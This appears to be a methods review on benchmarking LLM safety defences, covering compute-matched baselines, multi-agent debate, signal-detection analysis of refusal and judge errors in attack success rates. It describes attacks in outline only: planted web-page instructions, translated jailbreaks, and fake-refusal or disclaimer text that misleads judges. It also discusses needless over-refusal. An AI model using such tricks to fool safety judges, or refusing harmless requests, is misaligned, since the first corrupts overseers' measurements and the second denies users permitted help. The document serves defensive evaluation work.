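Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six open models and noted that the papers introducing several of the best-known ones hadn't reported what they cost to run. Spending more didn't reliably buy more safety. SmoothLLM was among the most expensive, yet the models still answered 16.9% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.5% without a defence. Self-Defend, which has the model examine the request before answering, cut this to 2.3%, although on one model it also refused more than half of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding requests. (The unsafe requests were plain ones. SmoothLLM targets jailbreaks that stop working when a few characters change, so this was a hard test for it.)

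The choice of baseline can decide whether a wrapper seems to work at all. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, built a "model-agnostic" system that judges whether a reply is harmful. One agent argues that the reply breaks a written policy, another defends it, and a third gives the verdict. Here is its average accuracy over a set of safety benchmarks, next to some simpler judges running on the same two models:

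| Judge | Llama-3-70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single prompt | 63% | 83% |
| Prompt that asks for reasoning | 86% | 85% |
| Several judges voting | 86% | 86% |
| CourtGuard, one round of debate | 85% | 86% |

CourtGuard's accuracy is 22 points higher than the ordinary prompt's on Llama and 3 points higher on GPT-OSS, but almost no higher than the reasoning prompt's on either model. A second round of debate brought Llama to 86%, level with the simpler methods. These results are little evidence that the debate itself improves accuracy, though CourtGuard does have the advantage that users can swap in a new policy document without retraining.

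### When a gain counts

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a general method for such comparisons. PACE is for multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model read each other's messages, but its logic applies to any wrapper that makes more than one call. It tracks six resources:

1. Thinking tokens, which the model writes as reasoning before its answer.
2. Total tokens, both read and written, over all calls.
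3. Cost in money.
4. Time taken.
5. The number of independent samples.
6. Calls to outside tools and checkers.

A baseline can rarely match a wrapper on all six. The tester therefore declares which resources to match before seeing any results, and marks as blank any that nobody measured. What the comparison can establish then depends on which side used more of the declared resources:

| | Wrapper scores higher | Baseline scores as high or higher |
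|---|---|---|
| Baseline used more | The gain counts against this baseline | Undetermined |
| Baseline used less | Undetermined | The gain is ruled out |

If a wrapper and its baseline use the same amount of computation, the comparison is informative whether or not the wrapper wins. Suppose instead that the amounts differ, and the wrapper uses 9,000 tokens per request. If it beats a baseline that uses 12,000, extra tokens can't explain the win. If a baseline that uses 3,000 does just as well, the wrapper's design has achieved nothing that a method with fewer tokens couldn't. But if the wrapper beats the 3,000-token baseline, which is the kind of result most papers report, the gain could come from the design or from the extra 6,000 tokens.

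In a 2025 experiment by Choi, Zhu and Li, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed, five agents answered a question, read each other's answers and then answered again. Averaged over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a majority vote over the agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. The vote uses only part of the debate's computation, so the gain can't be credited to the debating. Any wrapper that starts by drafting several answers can be compared with a vote over those drafts, without further calls to the model.

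### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the same rule to nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations. Five of the studies compared their systems with both a single answer and a *sampled baseline*, such as a vote over several independent answers. Multi-agent systems beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 wins against the single answer had exceeded the noise.

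In the eight studies with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. In the ninth, which had no such baseline, they scored 2.0 points higher. These averages show that beating a single answer is poor evidence that a system would beat a simpler use of the same computation. They don't show how often multi-agent systems help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi didn't choose the nine at random.

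### How many samples equal one debate?

Counting calls understates what a debate costs, because the agents also have to read each other's messages. PACE converts the total into single samples. Let K be the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the model's reply length divided by the combined length of prompt and reply. If each agent reads the others' messages from the previous round, one debate uses as many tokens as

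k = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

independent samples. KT is the number of calls. The rest is the reading: in each round after the first, K agents each read K − 1 messages.

Suppose a debate has three agents and two rounds, with prompts and replies of 500 tokens each, so that r = 0.5. Its six calls use 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 6,000. In round two, each agent also reads two 500-token messages, which adds 3,000 tokens across the three agents. The debate therefore uses 9,000 tokens, as many as nine single samples, which matches the formula: 6 + 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 9. A vote over three samples, one per agent, would use only a third as many tokens.

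The answer also depends on the base model, because models differ in how much they write. If another model replies to the same prompt with 2,000 tokens, r is 0.8 and the debate is equivalent to 10.8 samples. If a third model refuses in 50 tokens, r is about 0.09 and the debate is equivalent to about 6.5 samples. A baseline of nine samples would be too small for the model that writes 2,000 tokens and too large for the model that refuses, so the tester should size the baseline separately for each model on the panel.

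### One agent or several on the same budget

The best evidence on whether multi-agent systems beat simpler methods at equal cost concerns accuracy, not safety, and it points both ways.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of multi-agent system, giving each the same budget of thinking tokens. The comparison used questions that required combining several facts and models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, where it averaged 29% and the debate system averaged 37%. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and the debate system 38%.

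They also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that agents compute from C. A result called the data processing inequality states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can leave out information from the original text but can't add any about the answer. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads, though. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent systems to become competitive when that happens.

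Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reach the opposite conclusion. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, using up to about 20 times the computation of a single answer:

| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer with reasoning | 64.3% |
| Vote over independent answers | 68.7% |
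| Debate | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4% |

In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model propose answers, further layers of copies rewrite them, and a final call combines the results. It beat voting by 2.7 points with a similar amount of computation, which is close to the margin of error with 1,000 questions. Voting stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest version tested. Having the model repeatedly criticise and revise its own answer did worse than a single answer, despite using more computation.

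Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens, whereas Wunderlich and colleagues matched an estimate of running time that includes moving the model's weights through memory. The choice of model may also matter. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests on MMLU-Pro with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting at equal tokens. Debate scored 56.7%, close to voting's 58.1%, but used 40% more tokens. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced the messages between debaters with a placebo, answers to unrelated questions, accuracy fell only to 55.0%, so the content of the messages contributed little.

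Rankings can also change with the computation budget. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that the order of models on an accuracy benchmark reverses as the token limit changes. A wrapper that outperforms its baseline at one budget should therefore be compared with it at two or three.

### Longer reasoning and resistance to attacks

Extra computation can change safety even without a wrapper. In the OpenAI study *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues varied how long two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. On tasks with a clear rule, such as ignoring instructions planted in a web page, attack success usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks or told them what to expect.

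Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing its reasoning setting. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest of five settings and 22.6 at the highest. A compute-heavy wrapper that doubled the number of attempts needed against o1-preview would therefore have done no better than raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest.

The exception was plain misuse, where a user wants help with something harmful. Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning helped against an automated attacker that kept rewording such requests. They attribute this to ambiguity, because answering may no longer break the model's rules once a rewording has removed the obvious bad intent.

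Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same split on 12 open models. Raising the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to about 75%. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget. They also checked the reasoning for unsafe content, and by that measure longer reasoning made the models less safe. On one model, the share of planted instructions that left no trace in the reasoning fell from about 90% to under 20%. A test of a wrapper that lengthens reasoning therefore needs to specify whether users can see the reasoning.

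Later results on harmful requests are mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only after combining clues from a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. This fits the earlier findings if reasoning mainly helps a model notice things it would otherwise miss, since there is little to miss in a plainly harmful request. But *PowerBench* (2026) found that turning reasoning on made eight models refuse less often when users asked for help in shifting power. At the second reasoning level, the odds of refusal fell to 0.21 times their previous value, which would lower a 50% refusal rate to about 17%.

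The benefit of extra computation also depends on the base model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared three related image-reading models that had different amounts of training against manipulated images. Adding an instruction to ignore text in the image made the model with the most such training much harder to attack, made little difference to the middle one and seemed to make the one with the least easier to attack. In the paper's other tests too, extra computation helped most on models that were already robust. However, less safe models have more room to improve, so a wrapper that works partly through extra computation could give the larger gain to either the safest or the least safe models in a panel. Only a compute-matched baseline on each model would show how much of the difference comes from the computation.

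### Refuse if any sample refuses

For wrappers that make about three calls, a builder can make a simple safety baseline without writing any safety text:

1. Send the request to the bare model three times, with random sampling turned on.
2. If any of the three replies is a refusal, send the user a refusal.
3. Otherwise, send the first reply.

Suppose the bare model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and refuses a harmless one 5% of the time. If the samples are independent, a harmful reply gets through only when all three comply, which has a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance. A harmless request succeeds only if none of the three refuses, so over-refusal rises to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. With k samples, harmful compliance p becomes p^k and over-refusal q becomes 1 − (1 − q)^k.

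On paper, then, tripling the computation makes a model a hundred times safer, at the price of nearly three times as many needless refusals. A wrapper with three calls that cuts harmful compliance from 10% to 2% looks much less impressive next to that. (Whether such a trade counts as better safety or just more refusal is a separate question, for the next section.)

Taking the majority of the three replies is less strict. If the samples are independent, it lowers harmful compliance to 2.8% and over-refusal to 0.7%. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a similar defence that follows the majority and breaks ties in favour of caution. According to the paper, this defence takes three to five times as much computation as a single reply and fails whenever every sample is unsafe.

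### Repeated runs tend to agree

Independence is a poor assumption because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. If a model has a blind spot for one kind of request, it will probably comply all three times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured this effect in a study of stacked defences, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They ran the same automated attack repeatedly against an undefended open model, Vicuna-7B, with a fresh random start each time, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. The correlation between the successes of any two runs averaged 0.62, where 0 means the runs were unrelated and 1 means they always agreed. In a statistical model of all their results, differences between requests accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attack succeeded.

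For two runs that each succeed with probability p and have correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 10% and ρ = 0.62, this comes to 0.01 + 0.62 × 0.09, or 6.6%, whereas independent runs would give 1%. For three runs, pairwise correlations don't fix the answer exactly, but they limit it to between 3.2% and 6.6%. Under a standard model in which each request has its own fixed chance of success (a beta distribution), the figure is about 5%:

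| | One sample | Three independent samples | Three samples, correlation 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 10% | 0.1% | about 5% |
| Over-refusal | 5% | 14.3% | about 8% |

The last column assumes the correlation is the same on harmless requests, where Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't measure it. By these figures, the baseline halves harmful compliance instead of nearly eliminating it, and adds about three percentage points of over-refusal.

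The 0.62 is only a rough guide to plain resampling, because each of their runs searched for a new attack prompt. The baseline sends the same prompt three times, which probably makes the results agree more. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports a closer test, which gave 876 harmful prompts to each of four open models, 20 times per prompt, with different random seeds and levels of randomness. Depending on the model, the label (refused, partly complied or complied) changed at least once on only 18% to 28% of prompts. On the rest, resampling would have given the same result as a single reply.

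Resampling can also change the result more often on some models than on others. At the highest randomness setting, the label changed across five seeds on 23.6% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B but only 12.6% with Gemma 3 12B. With randomness turned off, resampling can gain very little. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that safety verdicts in that setting changed between runs on only 1.0% to 4.3% of items, because of small differences in hardware arithmetic. A tester should therefore run the baseline on every model and count the results rather than calculate them from the single-sample rates.

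Using different safeguards instead of repeated samples doesn't guarantee independence either. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, including filters, a safety prompt and a separate guard model that classifies prompts and replies. No pair was clearly more alike in its failures than two runs of the attack with no safeguard, but the safeguards were far from independent. Combining the individual results, the researchers predicted that the full stack would refuse 60% of the harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

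The kind of computation also matters more than the amount. In the same study, a defence that queried the model on four altered copies of each prompt and took a vote cut ASR from 74% to 65%. The guard model, with eight billion parameters, cut it to 3%, although 19% of attacks of a second type got past it. If a wrapper includes a guard model like this, the baseline should include one too, so that the guard's effect isn't attributed to the rest of the wrapper.

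### When the reasoning is hidden

Matching computation is harder on closed models, whose providers often hide some or all of the reasoning text. A tester can request the same reasoning budget for the wrapper and the baseline, but either may use less than its budget. When Tran and Kiela gave Gemini 2.5 a budget for a single call, its visible thinking levelled off well below the limit. The multi-agent systems showed more thinking under the same total budget because they made several calls. Telling the single agent to work through possible interpretations before answering increased its visible thinking and mostly improved its accuracy on the Gemini models.

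If a provider reports the number of reasoning tokens but hides the text, the count is enough to measure how much reasoning the model did. Otherwise the bill is a reasonable substitute, since providers generally charge for hidden reasoning. But many providers discount text they have recently processed, so the bill can understate how many tokens a wrapper uses if it resends the same instructions with every call. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore recommends logging raw tokens alongside billed ones.

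If neither figure is reliable, the tester can give the baseline more computation than the wrapper. For a wrapper that makes three calls, this could mean eight or ten baseline samples at the same reasoning setting. The amounts don't need to match exactly, because a win against a baseline that clearly used more computation still counts under the PACE rule. If the wrapper loses, the result is inconclusive, and the tester needs to repeat the test with fewer baseline samples.

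The number of calls is a poor measure of computation, especially across a panel of models. In *PowerBench*, the median reply used 84 reasoning tokens on GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort and 3,427 on DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort. At those rates, a three-call wrapper would use about 250 reasoning tokens on the first model and more than 10,000 on the second. Even on a single model, three wrapper calls may use more computation than three plain samples, because a call that reviews a draft takes the draft as extra input and may use more reasoning tokens.

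## Is the gain real safety, more refusal or a scoring error?

A system that refuses whenever any of three samples refuses has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the bare model, but it also refuses more harmless requests. Safety prompts and filters can have the same two effects without extra samples. If a wrapper has these effects on every model tested, a table of ASRs looks like strong evidence that the wrapper is model-agnostic. A scoring error can produce the same table, because a judge may label the same harmful content differently when the wrapper changes how the reply is written.

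### Discrimination and threshold

A witness who picks out more guilty suspects may have a good memory, or may just be readier to pick someone. Psychologists separate the two explanations with *signal detection theory*, which also works for refusals. Applied to them, it assumes that each request appears harmful to the model to some degree, and that the model refuses when this degree passes a threshold. Harmful requests appear more harmful on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so every threshold leads to some mistakes.

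*Discrimination* is the distance between the two groups. Its measure is d′:

d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that refuses both kinds of request equally often has a d′ of 0. The measure of the threshold, c, is −½ times the sum of the same two z values. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

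Suppose a wrapper has this effect on a model:

| | Bare | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80% | 92% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 14% |
| z for harmful requests | 0.842 | 1.405 |
| z for harmless requests | −1.645 | −1.080 |
| d′ | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| c | 0.40 | −0.16 |

If every reply that isn't a refusal is harmful, ASR falls from 20% to 8%, and a paper could truthfully report that the wrapper stops 60% of the attacks that succeeded without it. But the model refuses more harmful and harmless requests alike, and is no better at telling them apart.

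The calculation assumes that apparent harmfulness follows a normal curve with the same spread among harmful and harmless requests. If it varies more among harmful requests, moving the threshold alone can change d′. The calculation also treats all non-refusals alike, so a wrapper gets no credit for leading the model to offer a safe alternative. Finally, d′ depends on the test items, because harmless requests that sound dangerous are harder than cooking questions to distinguish from harmful requests.

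Rates of 0% and 100% need an adjustment because their z values are infinite. The usual adjustment adds half a refusal to each count and one request to each total. With it, a model that makes no mistakes gets a d′ of 3.6 on a test with 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, and 6.0 on one with 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. For very accurate models, d′ can depend more on the size of the test than on the model.

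### Lower ASR on every model, with no better discrimination

Here is an invented panel of three models with different levels of discrimination. The wrapper lowers c by 0.5 on each and leaves d′ alone:

| Model | d′ | ASR, bare | ASR, wrapped | Over-refusal, bare | Over-refusal, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 16% | 7% | 2% | 7% |
| B | 2.0 | 31% | 16% | 7% | 16% |
| C | 1.0 | 50% | 31% | 16% | 31% |

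Judged by ASR alone, the wrapper helps every model, and helps the least safe one most. But model C's improvement comes with the refusal of nearly a third of harmless requests. Reporting only the panel's average over-refusal rate, which rises from 8% to 18%, would hide most of this. A results table therefore needs ASR and the over-refusal rate for each model, with and without the wrapper.

Published tests often leave one of them out. Niloy and Rahaman measured how often three of their four defences blocked harmless prompts, but did not measure this for the fourth, a safety reminder, which cut ASR the most overall. The example refusals that Helm and colleagues tested lowered ASR largely by making models refuse more prompts of every kind.

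### What safety prompts change

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured d′ and c for 13 models under 72 system prompts. The prompts came in eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Ten open models answered 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt. Because of cost, the three closed models answered only 28 to 30.

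The prompts mostly moved the threshold for refusing. On all 13 models, c was lower with prompts that favoured refusing than with prompts that favoured answering, and the averages were 0.302 and 0.553. At the average d′ of about 2.37, that difference corresponds to refusing 81% of harmful requests instead of 74%, and 7% of harmless ones instead of 4%. More explicit instructions also lowered c, while average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The choice of prompt family had a small effect on d′, but its direction varied from model to model.

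This is good evidence that rewording a safety prompt mainly changes how readily a model refuses. It is less direct evidence about the effect of adding a safety prompt, because the main statistical tests compared prompts with each other and left out the condition with no safety prompt. The labels are also not very reliable. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the initial judging, and a person who checked 105 replies from the closed models agreed with the final label on 72.

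The result makes sense for wrappers that work through the base model, since a prompt can't easily give a model better judgement than it already has. A filter with its own classifier might do more because it adds a second source of information about each request, but it also has a threshold. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models and finds that they balance false alarms against misses very differently. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones, while the ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses. Comparing guard models at their default settings can therefore amount to comparing their thresholds.

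### Comparing wrappers at equal over-refusal

A fairer comparison sets every wrapper to the same over-refusal rate. This is easiest with a filter that gives each request a probability of harm:

1. Choose an acceptable over-refusal rate, such as 5%.
2. Run each base model with the filter on a set of harmless requests, and adjust the filter's threshold until the whole system refuses 5% of them.
3. Fix the threshold, then measure ASR and over-refusal on new requests.

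The target refusal rate for harmless requests has to apply to the whole system because the base model also refuses some of them. If the model refuses 8% without a filter, no filter can bring that down to 5%, so the tester has to choose a higher target. If the tester adjusts the filter's threshold separately for each model, the test measures how well the filter works after recalibration, not how well one fixed setting works across all the models.

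A safety prompt has no threshold to adjust, but a builder can write milder and stricter versions and compare those with similar over-refusal. Signal detection theory offers a rougher shortcut. If d′ stays fixed, a model that refuses a share f of harmless requests should refuse this share of harmful ones:

Φ(z(f) + d′)

where Φ turns a z value back into a rate. Take the bare model from the first example, which refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose another wrapper brings these rates to 92% and 8%. At 8% over-refusal, the bare model's d′ of 2.49 predicts that it would refuse 86% of harmful requests. So about half of the 12-point rise comes from a lower threshold, and the other half from better discrimination.

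This calculation is unnecessary when one wrapper has both the lower ASR and the lower over-refusal rate. *TERM* (2026) reports this for its own defence, which had the highest defence success rate and the lowest over-refusal rate of eight defences on all three main models. The paper plots the two rates against each other for each model, so the result is easy to check.

### When more refusal is worth having

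A lower threshold can still be a good choice. In the first example, the wrapper stops 12 more of every 100 harmful requests and refuses 9 more of every 100 harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

If one request in a thousand is harmful, the wrapper stops about 12 harmful replies per 100,000 requests and causes about 9,000 needless refusals. A harmful reply would have to be about 750 times as bad as a needless refusal for the wrapper's benefit to equal its harm. A harmful reply probably isn't that much worse at a shop's help desk, but it could easily be in a system that answers questions about dangerous pathogens. If one request in ten is harmful, a harmful reply would only have to be about 7 times as bad.

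A builder in the second position may reasonably want a wrapper that only makes models stricter. The accurate claim is then that the wrapper makes models refuse more. A one-sentence reminder might do the same, so the comparison with a generic reminder matters here too.

### Security, efficiency and utility

The guardrail survey by Wang and colleagues proposes measuring wrappers along three lines:

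- **Security** covers ASR and the share of attacks that get past the guardrail itself.
- **Efficiency** covers added delay and added memory use.
- **Utility** is the share of harmless requests that the guardrail wrongly blocks.

They tested 13 guardrail set-ups on Llama-3-8B against nine kinds of attack. Without a guardrail, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 23.7%. The lowest, 13.5%, came from a version of GuardReasoner that reasons about each request before the base model sees it, but it was also among the slowest and used the most memory. One version of SelfDefend cut ASR to 16.0% and flagged 22.1% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts. The utility measure leaves out the base model's own refusals, so a tester who wants to know what users experience must also count them.

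Measuring how many attacks pass the guardrail shows how much of the safety comes from the base model. Llama Guard, used as an input filter, let 70.4% of attacks through, but the attack success rate was only 22.7% because Llama-3-8B resisted most of them on its own. The filter had lowered that rate by just one percentage point. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which harmful requests arrived as pictures of text. On one model, 100 out of 100 requests were refused with a guardrail that reads images, and 91 with one that reads only text. The image-reading guardrail produced 99 of its 100 refusals, while the base model produced all 91 of the others. On a model that refuses less, the text-only guardrail would not give the protection that these results seem to show.

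Wang and colleagues also average five of the measures into one score. Prompt Guard ranks first on that score, although 59.7% of attacks get past it. A buyer choosing a wrapper for a particular model will learn more from the separate measures.

### The same content with a different verdict

Even with both refusal rates in the table, the results depend on the judge's accuracy. A safety prompt may lead a model to add a disclaimer or moral warning and then give the harmful answer. If the judge marks that response as safe because of the warning, ASR falls even though users get the same harmful content as before.

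Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested judges for this weakness. They took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, added fixed pieces of text before or after them, and left the replies themselves unchanged. They then counted how often each judge changed a correct verdict. These are the results for some of the text they added to harmful replies:

| Added text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, told to ignore tone | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
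|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that", then a hypothetical framing | 19.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Claim that the text is for a university course | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| Reflection on ethics | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Disclaimer | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

Random variation doesn't explain the largest figures. When GPT-4o-mini scored the unaltered replies three times, its verdicts were inconsistent on only 0.5% of them. Human annotators checked 100 changed verdicts from across the judges and confirmed 90 as errors. But most of the added text had little effect on most judges, and text that changed only the tone had much smaller effects than text that made a new claim. A wrapper that only adds disclaimers would probably shift scores by a few points at most.

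The judge's errors also depended on which model had written the reply. The fake refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39% of harmful replies from Vicuna-13B but on 8% of those from GPT-4. If a wrapper only made both models open with this refusal, and both had a true ASR of 40%, the measured ASR would fall by about 16 points for Vicuna and 3 points for GPT-4. The wrapper would appear to help Vicuna more, but the difference would come entirely from the judge's errors.

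Added text can also make a judge stricter. A moralising final paragraph led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful replies that it had missed, and no replies went from flagged to unflagged. A tester therefore can't assume that style always makes the wrapper look safer than it is.

### Keyword rules

Keyword rules, which only look for refusal phrases, are the cheapest judges and the easiest to mislead. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, putting "Here is the information you asked for." before a refusal changed all 287 of the keyword judge's correct verdicts.

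Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that a keyword rule counted far more attacks as successful than a model judge did. One family of attacks translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English. Across three models, the keyword rule counted 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) as successes, while a Qwen3 model that assessed whether the reply gave specific, convincing help counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

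A wrapper that made the models refuse these requests would cut ASR from 96% to almost zero under the keyword rule, but would prevent only about four harmful replies. The model judge's 2.7% is also uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues hadn't checked the judge against independent human labels.

Keyword rules can also make two similar models look different. Niloy and Rahaman first used a keyword rule and measured an ASR of 16.8% for Llama-3-8B and 40.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a judge that assessed the content of the replies, the figures were 17.2% and 18.4%, and the difference was no longer significant. The keyword rule didn't recognise refusals with curly apostrophes, so it counted 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 250 replies as successful attacks, which added nearly 20 percentage points to the model's ASR. It also counted many confused replies as successful attacks.

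A wrapper could create the same kind of gap between the same model's results with and without it. Suppose a safety prompt supplies a standard refusal sentence with a straight apostrophe. The rule would then detect refusals it had missed on the bare model. ASR would fall sharply on Llama-3.1-8B and hardly at all on models that already used straight apostrophes, even though no model had become safer.

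Answer format can also distort scores. The content judge in that study read only the first 500 characters of each reply, so a wrapper that added a long introduction could push harmful instructions past that limit. On multiple-choice tests, a wrapper can lower scores just by dropping the answer options, as the map-reduce scaffold did.

### Removing traces of the wrapper before scoring

*Blind scoring* means that the judge doesn't know which replies came from the wrapped system. A tester can set it up as follows:

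1. Give every reply a random label and shuffle the replies from all models and conditions together.
2. Remove tags, standard introductions and standard warnings that the wrapper adds. Apply the same removal rules to the bare replies.
3. Show the judge the original harmful request and the reply, but not the system prompt, the model's name or any rewritten version of the request.
4. Tell the judge to assess whether the reply contains specific, usable harmful content, whatever its tone.
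5. Score the unedited replies as well. If the wrapper's effect is much larger on those, much of it probably comes from style.

The judge needs to see the request as well as the reply. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their judge only the reply. This hid the experimental condition well, but a judge that can't see the request can't reliably recognise a reply that merely translates it. Removing text such as warnings from replies also needs care, because a warning sometimes replaces a dangerous detail.

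Judges sometimes refuse to score a reply. In the layered-safeguards study, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their judge refused to score 240 of 8,003 replies. Most of these came from one type of attack, and most were from attacks that had succeeded. Counting them as safe would have understated that attack's ASR by 7 to 9 points for each defence. A tester should pass such replies to another judge or a person.

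### Two unlike judges

A second judge helps most if it makes different errors from the first. The fake refusal misled GPT-4o-mini more than twice as often as Llama Guard 4, while the university framing misled Llama Guard 4 and barely affected GPT-4o-mini. Using both judges would expose many of these errors as disagreements. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports results under several safety judges because they agreed only moderately on individual replies.

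A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the replies it scores. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judging methods with human labels on 330 replies, none of which were outright refusals. The best method, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one. It agreed with the human labels 95.2% of the time, compared with 85.5% for JailbreakBench's single overall verdict.

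*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by contrast, found that judges performed close to chance on more than 6,000 human-labelled replies. Much of the gap probably arises because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out all the easy refusals. The low figures therefore show that judges are unreliable on the replies that decide an ASR, but they don't measure accuracy on a whole test. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the replies. One judge correctly scored 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

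The same study found some types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. A tester who sends only disagreements to a human will miss these errors, so humans also have to check some replies on which the judges agree.

### Checking the judge in each condition

Most papers validate a judge with a single overall accuracy figure. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, shows why this isn't enough for a comparison. Let p be the true ASR in one condition, α the share of safe replies that the judge wrongly calls harmful, and β the share of harmful replies that it misses. The measured ASR is

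p̂ = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p)

If the judge's error rates, α and β, are the same with and without the wrapper, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − α − β. The wrapper then looks less effective than it is, but the direction of the effect is right as long as the judge is better than chance. If either error rate differs between the conditions, the measured effect can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

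Crayton's own data concern false claims, not safety. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists under six prompts, and an automatic judge labelled replies that made unsupported claims. The judge agreed with a reference rater on 92.4% of a balanced sample, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. On 300 matched cases, the judge measured a difference of 9.3 points between a prompt that expressed certainty and a neutral one, while the reference rater measured 2.3 points. The reference rater was also a language model, so neither figure can be treated as the true difference, but the judge's high overall agreement clearly didn't make its comparison between prompts reliable.

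Human checks therefore need a random sample of replies from every model, both with and without the wrapper. The people labelling the replies shouldn't know the condition or the judge's verdict. *SARSteer* (2025) describes such a check for a defence on models that process audio, using 500 replies from five models in both conditions. The judge called 43 safe replies unsafe and 3 unsafe replies safe. The paper concludes that its measured safety gain is, if anything, too small. That would follow if the false-alarm rate was the same with and without the defence, but the counts are pooled, so readers can't check this. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports human results for each condition separately. On one model, people judged 20 of 20 attacks successful without the defence and none of 18 with it, so judge error is unlikely to explain the gain.

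### Correcting for judge error

With human labels for both conditions, a tester can estimate α and β in each and solve the equation for the true ASR:

p = (p̂ − α) / (1 − α − β)

Here is an invented case in which the judge raises more false alarms on the bare model and misses more harm on the wrapped one:

| | Bare | Wrapped | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured ASR | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
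| False alarms (α) | 10% | 2% | |
| Missed harm (β) | 5% | 20% | |
| ASR after separate corrections | 23.5% | 23.1% | 0.4 points |
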